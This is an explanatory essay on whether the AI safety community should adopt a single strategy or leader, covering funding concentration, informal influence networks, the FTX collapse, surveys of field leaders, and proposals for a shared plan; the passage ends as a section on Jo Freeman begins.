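# Should the AI safety community have one strategy and one leader?

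## What is being argued about

The AI safety community is a loose collection of people and organisations that try to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Some of them fear that humans will lose control of systems more capable than themselves. Others worry more about people using such systems as weapons or to seize power. They work in university groups, independent research institutes, policy organisations that promote legislation, campaign groups, foundations that fund much of this work, and the companies that build the most capable AI. Nobody leads the whole community, and its members have argued on and off for about ten years about whether somebody should.

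*Map of AI Safety v2* sorts the community's organisations and projects into 16 categories, including advocacy, governance, funding, forecasting, career support and three kinds of research (capabilities, conceptual and empirical). The community is small. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese (2025) estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents did technical work and 500 did non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. He counted staff at AI safety organisations, so his estimate mostly leaves out people who work on the problem elsewhere, such as in ordinary computer science departments.

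A company with 1,100 staff would have a chief executive and know who worked there. *The structures of companies vs fields* contrasts Google, which hires people and gives them a level, with AI safety, where it is very unclear who belongs and what anyone's role is. People also dispute whether there is one community. In the comments on *Informal leadership structures and AI safety* (2026), a call for recognised leaders, a reader asked whether campaigners who want to pause or ban AI belong with researchers who want to align it, which means making its goals match what people intend. A leader of both camps would have to speak for people who disagree about whether anyone should be building the technology.

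Much of the argument took place in two related communities that many early members of AI safety came from. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. The rationalists gathered around the web forum LessWrong to practise clearer thinking. Much of what follows was written about one of these communities and applies only partly to AI safety.

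### Why "strategy" is wider than research

Suppose a research group finds a reliable way to stop a capable model from doing damage even when its goals are bad. The method protects nobody until AI companies use it. Voluntary adoption depends on good relations with the companies. Legally required adoption depends on legislators, and so partly on voters. But a campaign that wins over voters by attacking the companies may lead them to cut off the researchers' access to their models. Someone who set only the research priorities would therefore control only part of the strategy, and perhaps not the most decisive part.

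Researchers who choose cautious words to be taken seriously can make it harder for campaigners to alarm the public, and some campaigners already object. In *Designing the DIP*, the campaign group ControlAI complains that people who know of the extinction risk have for over a decade spoken of it differently to insiders and to outsiders. One of its examples is a well-known technical paper, co-written by Dario Amodei, now head of the AI company Anthropic, which discusses accidents and never mentions extinction. ControlAI is a party to this dispute, however, and it seems fairly ordinary for a technical paper to stick to technical problems. *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), an article in Transformer, makes a related criticism. It faults a technical community for sounding the alarm before it had built a broad coalition to turn public anxiety into political action.

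Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, by the researchers Davidson and Hadshar, discusses who should build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most human intellectual work). That dispute is separate from the question of how the people trying to make such AI safe should organise themselves.

### A plan, an owner, a funder and a service provider

People who ask for "more coordination" may have any of four quite different arrangements in mind.

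A **shared plan** is a public document that sets out what work the community needs and how the pieces fit together. It can exist without a leader, and it has no authority over independent groups, so a policy institute that disagrees with it can carry on as before. It has an effect only if people choose to use it, for example when a newcomer is deciding what to study or a donor is looking for gaps to fund.

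A **strategy owner** is a person or body recognised as responsible for the movement's overall strategy and for how its parts fit together. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, used the example of a child drowning in a shallow pond to distinguish kinds of responsibility. A passer-by could help, but a lifeguard has signed up to help, and a strategy owner would be in the lifeguard's position. How much the owner could require of other groups would depend on the **mandate**, a stated grant of authority that sets out what a leader may decide, for whom and for how long. A mandate could come from an election, an agreement among existing organisations, or **sortition**, which means choosing office-holders or selectors by lot.

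Even a broad mandate would bind only the groups that accepted it. MacAskill made this point about effective altruism, where a central body could not tax members as a government does or fire them as a company does. Organisers could keep a dissenter out of events, funders could withhold money, and moderators could remove the person from the forum, but the dissenter could still carry on and call the work effective altruism.

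A **dominant funder** has more practical power than either of these, and less responsibility. According to *Informal leadership structures and AI safety*, the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplies more than half of the money in this ecosystem and never asked to lead it. Such a funder cannot order a group to do anything, but it can refuse a grant, which may have much the same effect on a group without other donors. This is a case of **informal leadership**, meaning influence that people hold through money, reputation or friendship, without a mandate and without any way for others to withdraw it. A dominant funder can also be a **single point of failure**, meaning a person, funder or organisation whose error or collapse would damage the whole movement. A strategy owner can be one too, which is one of the standing objections to having a strategy owner.

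An **umbrella body** here means an organization that offers services separate groups would struggle to provide alone, such as conferences, directories and job boards. *AISafety.com Resources for AI Safety* describes one such hub, a list of lists covering courses, jobs, events and funders, which volunteers largely built. Its maintainers have little authority beyond deciding what goes on the lists. MacAskill gave a more established example from his own profession, the American Philosophical Association. It runs what he believed to be the three largest philosophy conferences, yet philosophers rarely think about it. He recalled that it also used to carry the job adverts, until two philosophers set up a better job board and everyone moved to it.

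These arrangements can overlap, since a funder could publish a plan and an umbrella body with members could elect an owner. But people can be misled when they infer one from another. Someone who sees a single large funder and a single organisation running the conferences may reasonably assume that there is a plan and that somebody is in charge of it. MacAskill warned that it was often wrong to assume better-informed people had worked everything out, especially about things that nobody was doing.

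### Central in one respect, dispersed in another

**Centralisation** is the degree to which a few people decide what the whole group does. In June 2023 MacAskill broke it into five dimensions and gave his impression of where EA stood on each.

| Dimension | Questions | MacAskill's reading of EA, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making power | How far does a small group determine what everyone does? Does it control the money? Who answers for success or failure, and is that formal? | In the middle |
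| Ownership | Does anyone legally own the name, the brand or other defining parts? | Very decentralised |
| Group membership | How hard is it to get in or to leave, and how sharp is the boundary? | Fairly decentralised |
| Information flow | Does information run only downwards from the decision-makers, or also upwards and sideways? | Fairly decentralised |
| Culture | Do people feel able to think and act on their own, or do they feel they ought to defer to high-status members or to the majority? | In the middle |

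He also ranked familiar institutions from most centralised (North Korea) to least (the American startup scene). He placed EA roughly level with many social movements and with looser religious groups such as Protestantism. The ranking is highly subjective, as he acknowledged. The five dimensions are more useful, because a movement can score high on one and low on another.

Effective altruism (EA) was highly decentralised in ownership and membership but highly centralised in funding, as the Global Challenges Project, a case MacAskill mentions, shows. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs EA conferences, also supported student groups. Emma Abele and James Aung thought it was supporting some of them badly, so they set up the Global Challenges Project as a rival. They didn't need the Centre's permission, because nobody owned the name "effective altruism" or controlled entry to the movement.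 But their money came from Open Philanthropy, which at the time supplied around 70% of the funding for building the EA movement. MacAskill estimates that a movement-building project with a budget of $1 million a year or more probably could not do without Open Philanthropy's funding.

MacAskill counts money as part of decision-making power. It seems better to separate the two when asking about AI safety, because in the same case a funder controls most of the money and still pays for competition with an established organisation.

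### What separate action costs

Imagine that two AI policy groups visit the same senator in one month. One wants a bill that makes developers liable for the harm their systems do. The other wants a licensing scheme that would shield licensed developers from that liability. The senator's staff conclude that the experts disagree and drop the issue. Meanwhile, three organisations each spend half a year writing an introductory course for new researchers, with nearly the same reading list. Nobody drafts the technical standard that either bill would have needed, because each group assumes that another is writing it.

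**Coordination costs** are the time, money and delay involved in making separate groups' actions fit together, plus the losses when they don't. They include the lost bill, the two surplus courses and the missing standard, as well as the meetings that might have prevented them. A leader would not eliminate these costs, since groups would still spend time waiting for decisions or writing reports for the leader. Duplication is also not always wasteful, because students can pick the best of the three courses if they differ in quality.

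Secrecy and publicity raise a more serious problem. Suppose five groups independently discover the same dangerous technique, and each must decide whether to publish it. Four correctly judge that publication would do harm. The fifth overrates the benefits and publishes, so the technique becomes public despite the others' restraint. This is the **unilateralist's curse**: when several actors can each take an action alone, the one who most overrates it tends to act, so harmful actions happen too often. A central decision-maker could have stopped the fifth group, but might also have made the same mistake on behalf of all five.

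### From a website to a movement, 2016 to 2026

The early arguments about leadership started with the website LessWrong. On 27 November 2016, Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a charity that ran workshops on reasoning, published *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus*. She thought the community had a real chance of helping humanity survive, but that its members had to build on each other's thinking to do so. They therefore needed a single place where people reply to each other, share terms, and can assume that everyone has read the same core posts. LessWrong had once been such a place, but by 2016 its writers had scattered, and good work was appearing without anyone being obliged to answer it.

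Salamon was asking for a central flow of information, which doesn't require a leader, but the comments turned almost immediately to who should be in charge. One reader complained that LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had left but as far as anyone knew still held a veto, and that nobody could tell who owned or ran the site. Another said the result was paralysis, because nobody felt entitled both to design changes and to spend money, and the people who felt entitled to do one or the other had more important things to do. The proposed remedy was a "BDFL", or benevolent dictator for life, a half-joking title from open-source software. Salamon nominated a moderator known as Vaniver, who would have authority to set community norms, decide on changes to the site and raise funds for it. Several people seconded the nomination. Vaniver held off accepting, partly to give others time to suggest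 alternatives.

Then somebody asked who had the authority to appoint him, and suggested that handing over the domain name would be enough. That works for a website, which has an owner, a database and a password, but a movement of independent organisations has nothing equivalent to hand over. Every later proposal for a leader of AI safety therefore needs another source of authority. Another commenter noted that a community can make somebody a dictator but can only hope that he will be benevolent.

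Another LessWrong discussion raised the wider question of whether the rationalists as a whole should have a leader. It took place when the Trump administration had some 4,000 posts to fill. One reader wrote, "To coordinate we need a leader that many of us would sacrifice for," and named Yudkowsky, the investor Peter Thiel and the blogger Scott Alexander as the obvious candidates. The reader also wanted a process for choosing a legitimate leader. When pressed on what the job would involve, the reader imagined someone who could tell members which cause to fund, what to write to their congressman, whom to help get a job and whom to exclude.

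The replies anticipated much of the next decade's debate. One reader argued that respected people already talked to each other and could coordinate without a chief, whereas a single leader would make each mistake do more damage and feed the charge that LessWrong was a personality cult. Another preferred a small group who would meet now and then and publish a common statement, plus a paid community coordinator who need not be famous. A third thought that hierarchy helps people coordinate but makes them less creative, and so proposed generating ideas first and centralising once it was obvious what needed doing. That proposal depends on everyone recognising when that point has been reached, and nobody in the exchange offered a test for it.

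The mood changed after FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major EA donor, collapsed in November 2022. *Some important questions for the EA leadership* (2022) asked whether a narrow and largely unaccountable group of funders and thinkers should hold so much control. In June 2023, MacAskill published an analysis in which he leaned, with much hesitation, towards less centralisation.

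By 2025 some members were asking less for a leader than for a comprehensive public plan for AI safety that anyone could criticise and improve. *The missing piece* similarly calls for a "grand strategy" for AI. Calls for leaders returned in 2026, when *Informal leadership structures and AI safety* argued that the movement "desperately needs" explicit, formal leadership. *Path to victory* sets out a plan. It also argues that many of EA's old ways of thinking about impact, which came from global health, do not carry over to AI safety, and that nobody developed proper replacements.

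## Who steers AI safety now, and how far its leaders agree

According to the 2026 essay that called for formal leaders, three groups have outsized informal influence over AI safety: the foundation Coefficient Giving, the AI company Anthropic, and the people around Constellation, a research centre that grew out of a group of friends sharing an office. None of the three claims to lead the movement. Coefficient's influence is the easiest to check because it comes from making grants.

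### One foundation's share of the money

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It was on track for over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, put all of Coefficient's grants to the field up to 2023 at $330 million.

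The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) sets Coefficient beside the other grantmakers:

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | 2026, expected ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Six smaller funders | 29 | 50 |

On these figures, Coefficient supplied about 72% of the listed money in 2025 and will supply about 56% in 2026. The essay's claim of "more than 50%" looks about right, although it includes no calculation. MacAskill's 2023 figure of 70% was for movement-building in effective altruism, so it isn't evidence of a trend in AI safety funding.

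Many of the bulletin's numbers are guesses. Its estimate for Longview, which mostly advises rich donors on where to give, comes from doubling the growth that Longview's website showed over half a year. The bulletin counts some money twice, because Coefficient gives to some of the smaller grantmakers, and it leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Much of the fall in Coefficient's share comes from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation's programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. Without the foundation, Coefficient's share for 2026 is about 65%. A group that wants money from neither Coefficient nor the OpenAI Foundation has about $530 million to apply for, two-thirds of it from Longview's donors.

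Coefficient Giving now shapes the field at least as much by proposing projects as by refusing to fund them. Its president, Emily Oehlsen, wrote that when her staff think an organisation should exist and doesn't, they consider it part of their job to help create it. They also encourage existing grantees to come back with bigger plans. They approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving, and recommended more than $70 million over two years for the research lab Redwood Research. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute.

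This is a good part of what a strategy owner would do. Coefficient's staff look for gaps in the field and pay people to fill them, and one of its teams works on what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years. But nobody outside Coefficient gave it this job or can take it away. Few people make these choices, too. A recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, said a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million.

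More donors would not necessarily mean that more people make these decisions. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organization directed over $200 million, across all its causes, from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, more than double the previous year's figure. That protects grantees if one fortune disappears, but it does little for a researcher whose ideas Coefficient's staff dislike, because the same staff advise those donors.

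In August 2023 the organisers of the Meta Coordination Forum, a gathering of people who run effective altruism organisations, asked invitees how much their organisation's priorities ended up deferring to Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient. On a scale from 1 (no deference) to 7 (total deference), the average answer was 4.4. The average for deference to the Centre for Effective Altruism was 2.1. Of the 45 invitees, 41 responded, but they were mainly people building the effective altruism movement, and the invitees included several Open Philanthropy staff, who could not be expected to report independence from it.

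Readers of MacAskill's 2023 analysis drew opposite conclusions from the same facts. One reader rated effective altruism about eight out of ten for centralisation, because one organisation had most of the money and another ran the central structures. A second reader replied that the organisations all wrote their own plans, and that Open Philanthropy did not in practice threaten to defund anyone who chose differently. Both can be right, because a funder that never makes threats still determines which plans get enough money to grow large, and applicants can see from its past grants what it tends to fund.

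Jaan Tallinn, who pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, is a second funder with different views. He wants restrictions on AI such as speed limits, liability laws and off-switches, along with constructive work such as safety specifications. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, the fund recommended money for 89 organisations in 2025, and 86% of the total went to AI. The fund supports projects that Coefficient passes over, but Coefficient expects to spend more than thirty times as much in 2026.

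### When a donor failed

In 2022 the FTX cryptocurrency exchange seemed to offer a way out of this dependence. That February its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and several colleagues opened the FTX Future Fund. They listed AI among its main interests and planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. On 10 November, as the exchange collapsed, the fund's team resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants. Groups that had already received money faced possible demands to return it. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, eventually paid the bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million.

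Nobody had the authority to respond for the movement. The bankruptcy court dealt with FTX's assets, and each charity's board decided how that charity would respond. Open Philanthropy invited grantees who had lost their funding to apply to it, which helped them but made the field more dependent on its one remaining large donor. MacAskill, who had worked with the Future Fund, wrote in 2023 that when something went wrong, often nobody was formally responsible for it or for making sure that someone was.

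The Forum's organisers asked the same 41 people what the movement should learn from that year. Seven mentioned better governance, including more varied funding, and six wanted some capacity to respond to crises. Respondents leaned towards agreeing that there was "a leadership vacuum in the EA community that someone needs to fill" (4.85 out of 7), but the statement combines two claims, and at least one respondent saw a vacuum but didn't want it filled. It isn't obvious that a formal leader would have helped in 2022, since a movement choosing one that spring might well have picked somebody close to its newest and richest donor.

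### Jobs, lunches and invitations

According to the 2026 essay, Anthropic influences the field through careers and attention. Topics that its researchers take up or endorse become popular elsewhere. Its staff expect very powerful AI soon, and many outsiders have come to expect the same. Having a job at Anthropic gives a person standing, and turning one down gives even more. These are one observer's impressions, and nobody seems to have measured them, for example by checking whether other groups' research topics follow Anthropic's papers. The impressions do fit with the view of one respondent to a 2026 survey of field leaders, who thought most AI safety fellowships worked as internship programmes for the AI companies. If so, donors outside the companies are paying to train people whose work the companies will then direct.

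The companies also have advantages that no charity can match. Campos and Schiff point out that these companies pay much higher salaries and have the data and computing power needed to build the systems that safety researchers want to study. A researcher who wants access to the most capable models has a practical reason to stay on good terms with their owners.

Constellation's influence is harder to define. The essay, whose author had spent time both inside and outside the network, says that people from Redwood Research, the testing organisation METR, Anthropic and Coefficient seemed to decide much of what counted as fashionable and who counted as legitimate, mostly through conversation. Someone who eats lunch at Constellation hears about a research direction months before its publication and can casually mention an idea to a grantmaker. The essay describes friends giving each other honest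 advice, not a conspiracy. But a researcher in another city can't join these conversations, or even find out that they took place.

Leaders' meetings are somewhat more visible. The Centre for Effective Altruism usually ran an annual gathering of about 30 senior people, first called the Leaders' Forum and later the Coordination Forum. It also runs the Summit on Existential Security for people who work on threats to humanity's survival. The organisers of the 2023 Forum said that the group was not a decision-making body and that they were not trying to produce a single grand strategy. Attendees made their own decisions afterwards. This probably describes their formal powers accurately, but some of the same people control large budgets, and hearing the same arguments for a few days can affect what they all do next.

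The influence of the three groups also overlaps. Coefficient funds Redwood, and Redwood's staff belong to the Constellation circle, along with people from Anthropic and Coefficient. Counting the groups as three independent centres of power would overestimate how many separate opinions there are.

### New money and a fight over a bill

In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and many employees are becoming rich enough to be large donors. Giving 1% of the founders' pledge to AI safety would roughly match what Coefficient expects to spend on the subject in 2026.

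None of this money is certain to arrive. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reported that the pledge is voluntary and revocable, according to the company's filing. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and charities that work on global poverty and animal welfare are hoping for the same money. The amount also depends on Anthropic's share price. AI safety groups that grew to fit these pledges would repeat part of the FTX mistake, although Anthropic has a large real business and the pledges are public. They would also have a problem that FTX's grantees did not, because their donors would own stock in a company whose products the groups exist to scrutinise.

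Political money arrived sooner. In 2026 two members of Congress, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, presented a nearly 300-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have turned the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI into federal law and strengthened the government's AI testing centre. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development, a change the industry had long wanted. According to *The Flood*, by the policy analyst Leicht, prominent safety groups rejected the draft outright, and one of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan that did not mention the safety provisions.

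Leicht thinks these groups acted as they did because they expected a better deal later and had allied themselves with labour unions, child-safety groups and populists who would never trade state laws for a narrow bill on advanced AI. He is not neutral, since he liked the draft and wanted it to get a fairer hearing. Even so, his account shows that a few organisations in effect decided the "AI safety" position on a major bill, without needing the agreement of the researchers, the funders or the other policy groups. These organisations had experienced lobbyists and money for advertising, which few others had.

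The same thing happened in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes candidates who favour strict AI rules, spent heavily against Alex Bores, and the rival network Public First spent heavily for him. Leading the Future had started with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Leicht puts the spending on Bores's behalf at $19 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, the favourite from the start. Many early donors disliked the outcome, and according to Leicht some candidates began avoiding the subject of AI altogether.

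A favourite won and Bores became better known, so one primary can't show whether the spending was a mistake. But it does show how the agenda gets set when new money arrives quickly. Leicht describes donors who disagree about nearly everything. Some would nationalise the AI companies, while others would let them release products freely so that the public can find the faults. He argues that only a handful of political groups will be able to take these donors' money, so the donors will end up paying for those groups' strategy whether or not they agree with it.

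### What leaders say when somebody asks them

A single strategy would be easier to justify if the people working on AI safety already agreed on most of it. Three attempts to find out whether they agree have used small groups of prominent people.

In 2023 Justen, Base and Li, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, sent questions to 54 AI safety experts at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups in the field. They asked which kinds of people the field most needed, what infrastructure it lacked and how it should relate to effective altruism. Nineteen experts replied. They agreed reasonably well on whom to recruit, and information security experts ranked highest. A majority thought most organisations with an effective altruism brand should drop it if they wanted to contribute to AI safety.

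They agreed much less on the larger questions. About five thought policy work had high leverage in the next few months, and four or five said something similar of the whole field for the next one to two years. About eight wanted to save effort and money because they expected opportunities to stay as good for five to ten years. Assuming that AI safety then received 30% of effective altruism's resources, respondents thought its share should be anywhere from about 20% to about 100%. Some wanted a ban or pause on advanced AI. One complaint about the field was "the absence of workable plans".

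Thirty-five of the 54 people asked did not answer, so the number of the 54 who favoured pacing themselves could be anywhere from eight to 43 (15% to 80%). The 54 were also not a random sample, and Justen and colleagues advised reading the results as the opinions of experts whom the Centre's experienced staff knew well. People who think effective altruism damages AI safety research would be less likely to be on that list, and perhaps less likely to reply.

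*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), published by the research organisation FAR AI, reports on 17 interviews held between March 2023 and February 2024. McLean asked what the first human-level AI would look like, how it might cause a catastrophe, what the AI safety community would have done in a world where the community prevented one, and what mistakes the community had made. He chose interviewees for variety of opinion and background, seniority, and availability. Nobody he approached at MIRI was available, which is awkward because several interviewees criticised MIRI.

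When asked how the community might have averted disaster, eight people pointed to technical solutions and seven to regulation, though two others were unenthusiastic about regulation. Six wanted to spread a safety mindset among AI developers. The most popular research direction was mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its outputs, which six people favoured and two spoke against. People disagreed more directly about past mistakes. Some thought the community had been wrong to speed up the race between the leading AI companies by supporting them, while others thought it had been wrong to campaign for a pause.

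McLean didn't raise every topic with every interviewee, so a count such as "seven favoured regulation" means only that at least seven did and thought it worth mentioning. The interviews do show that well-informed people held incompatible views on central questions. McLean found more opposition than he had expected to the standard picture, in which a misaligned AI takes over.

The newest survey, from February 2026, questioned people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security. Fifty-nine allowed the organisers to publish their answers. The organisers did not report how many people they had asked, so the response rate is unknown. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Asked when there would be a 50% chance of AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, half of the respondents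 gave a date between 2031 and 2036.

They also rated whether particular problems should get more or fewer resources. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, for instance by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, they leaned very slightly towards fewer resources for preventing AI systems from taking over by themselves, the problem that most of the field developed around. People who expected highly capable AI by 2032 tended to want more resources for this problem, while people who expected it later tended to want fewer. Respondents could also each name up to three areas for significantly more investment. Advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy ranked near the top, while technical safety research ranked tenth of 14, chosen by only 15%.

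The organisers asked about additional resources, so somebody who thinks technical research is vital but already well funded would leave it out. That last result therefore does not show that respondents rejected technical work. A reader also pointed out that some people may have assumed a fixed budget, so that more for one problem meant less for another, while others wanted everything to grow. A leader who wanted to base a budget on these answers would first have to find out how each person had understood the question.

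The invitation list drew the sharpest criticism. One reader estimated that the invited group represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. He added that the organisers had reported agreement on the danger of people seizing power with AI after promoting essays by some of the group's best-known members, several of which stressed that danger. The organisers accepted that they had selected for certain views, but replied that attendees' votes soon decided which essays were most prominent and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading any of them. Another reader listed five schools of thought, including MIRI's and the pause campaigners', and an attendee thought about half of them were decently represented.

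This selection probably makes the answers more alike than the whole field's would be. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, half of the typical dates for full automation fell between about 2045 and some time after 2120, according to one reader's interpretation of its chart. The definitions differed, but not by enough to explain a gap of that size. So the agreement at the Summit may be due largely to who attended, while the disagreements appeared despite this selection.

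The newest survey of the field's leaders had no separate category for a slowdown, pause or moratorium on AI. One respondent said it deserved one and would have given it the highest rating. The omission matters more than any of the survey's averages, because this is probably the question on which the leaders disagree most.

### Stopping superintelligence or making it safer

Campaigners such as PauseAI want governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI, and some people want to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Many researchers work instead on making such systems safe, often inside the companies trying to build them. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff trace much of the disagreement to two judgements. The first is how hard the technical problem is. Some people expect language models to become good enough to do much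 of the safety research themselves, while others think this will fail or backfire and that only a halt will work. The second is how to view the companies. Some people think OpenAI and Anthropic take the danger more seriously than their competitors, while others see them as the main culprits for speeding up AI development.

Evidence can't easily settle either of these, because the catastrophe in question has never happened and would allow no second attempt. People will also struggle to agree on future decisions when they still disagree about one made years ago, Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics say the grant helped to accelerate AI. Defenders answer that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's attention to safety.

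They also disagree about tactics. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes the "inside game", in which advocates work in companies, governments and think tanks. This approach helped to produce the UK's AI Security Institute, parts of the EU's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump has since rescinded. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US objects that some safety people still sort AI companies into good and bad when all of them are in the same dangerous race. Others fear the allies a mass campaign would attract. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, expects passionate people who understand the problem poorly to overwhelm any broad alliance.

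Some work would still serve both sides. Among McLean's interviewees, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US wanted governments to have emergency powers to shut down data centres running a rogue AI. Ben Cottier, a researcher, wanted studies of how to build off-switches and how an international watchdog could detect that someone was training a large model. Both a global pause and a treaty allowing development under safety rules would need that kind of detection, so a common plan could fund it without choosing between them. Tallinn's fund already supports both restrictions on AI and tools for making it safer.

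Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote a report on AI activism for the research group Social Change Lab, thinks the climate movement shows how this might work. Its groups disagree about methods, but their shared goal of slowing and reversing global heating has been enough to hold them together. She suggested that AI groups might find a common aim if they met regularly. But "prevent an AI catastrophe" is vaguer than "reduce emissions". People who share that aim can still disagree about whether a talented graduate should take a job at Anthropic, or whether a donor should fund a campaign against the company, and one side would often see the other's success as a setback.

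A single strategy could therefore cover shared tools and perhaps some ground rules, such as giving notice before attacking another group's bill. It could also include a promise by researchers to back a halt if tests produced certain dangerous results. The two camps would have to agree in advance on which results would count, but many of those who want a halt think the existing evidence is sufficient. A written plan could leave open whether the companies should stop, but a single leader would find that harder because journalists would ask.

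## The proposals for a common plan or leader, and the objections

The most detailed proposal for a shared plan came in 2025 from a newcomer to AI safety with a background in business strategy. At an effective altruism conference, the newcomer had asked about 30 people working on AI what the overall plan was. They had no common answer, and many didn't think of their own work as part of a wider strategy.

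The proposal includes a simple check for any project: if it succeeds completely, will AI be safe? Suppose the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group, finds a way of training AI that solves alignment. OpenAI might have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars retraining its models to use the method, and nobody can make it do so. An agreement between the United States and China to stop racing would leave other countries and small private groups free to continue. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote about this "deployment problem" in 2022, and the proposal's author was surprised that it had not become a major area of work since.

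This check is more useful when applied to all of the field's projects together than to any one of them, because it then shows which necessary job nobody is doing. A single project shouldn't be expected to pass, just as a seat belt can't make driving safe by itself, and failing doesn't mean the project needs a new strategy.

The author's own brief draft plan was to solve four problems (AI with the wrong goals, deliberate misuse, runaway superintelligence and accidents) and then find a way to enforce the solutions worldwide. The author called the plan hastily made and immediately found gaps in it. For example, inspectors may be unable to detect training as it becomes more efficient and developers can spread it across many sites. But the author considered visible gaps an advantage, since they would show researchers and donors where they were needed. In the author's example, which uses invented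 numbers, a plan might show that 5% of the field works on enforcement when a third of it should.

### How a living plan would work

The plan would be on one page of the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Readers could open each part to see its smaller problems, down to individual research questions. Where people disagreed, they would debate that point separately, vote on the answers and record their reasons. An answer with broad support would replace the old one, and the page would change too if the answer affected the top level of the plan. Rival approaches could stay on the page but receive fewer resources, and a pause in AI development could accompany the main plan to allow more time.

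Critics would ideally have to propose something better. The author thought that this community was very good at finding faults, and that rejecting a plan without replacing it would leave everyone where they started. AI-Plans, a website that already lets people post plans and vote on them, offers some evidence for this. A commenter found only one plan there with a score above zero, though that could also mean that hardly anybody votes.

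Forum votes are a weak basis for a movement's plan. MacAskill had warned two years earlier that the Forum overrepresents people who spend a lot of time online or hold strong views. Few legislative aides or laboratory engineers would vote there on which enforcement scheme is best.

The field already has plans. The author reviewed several and thought one of them, A Narrow Path, was good enough to become the community's first official plan. Its first step is to halt the development of the most powerful AI, so adopting it would mean taking a side in the field's deepest dispute. Researchers on the other side would presumably ignore it.

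The author also considered the objection that having no plan would be better, because directing resources to one approach this early might shut out an odd idea that turns out to be right. The author replied that people who agree with this should make a broad search the official plan, perhaps for two years, and then concentrate on whatever has worked best. A search with a deadline is better than drifting. But during those two years nobody could use the plan to tell people that their projects were misguided, which was supposed to be one of its main benefits. The author answered several other objections in the same way, by changing the plan to accommodate them, and a plan that accommodates enough objections no longer rules anything out.

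*The missing piece* makes a more ambitious proposal for a grand strategy. It defines this as a set of instructions for what each of several actors should do in every situation it may face. The proposed project would build software that extracts arguments from writing on AI safety and turns them into a network of linked probabilities, so that two people could find the particular belief they disagree on. The paper cites the eradication of smallpox and the development of Linux, a free operating system, as examples of many actors following a coherent strategy. Both are awkward examples for a plan without a leader, because the World Health Organization ran the smallpox campaign and Linus Torvalds had the final say on what went into the core of Linux.

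An organiser who had tried to coordinate American AI safety advocates wrote that the effort had been somewhat helpful. But the organiser doubted that groups would converge on one task without a leader just because they knew what the others were doing, since they have different funders, principles and interests. The French centre CeSIA, for example, works on red lines, which are precise limits that no AI system may cross, because it thinks even rival governments could accept them. Its staff would not drop that work on learning that an American group prefers liability laws. A shared plan would therefore probably do more to guide newcomers and new donors than to redirect established organisations.

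### Jo Freeman and the case for formal leaders

The 2026 essay that called for formal leadership took its main argument from the women's liberation movement. In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, Freeman (1972) criticised the belief that the movement's groups should have no leaders or structure. She had helped to found the first one in Chicago in 1967. The groups suited consciousness-raising, in which women talked about their lives and learned from each other, but they usually failed when members wanted to get something done.

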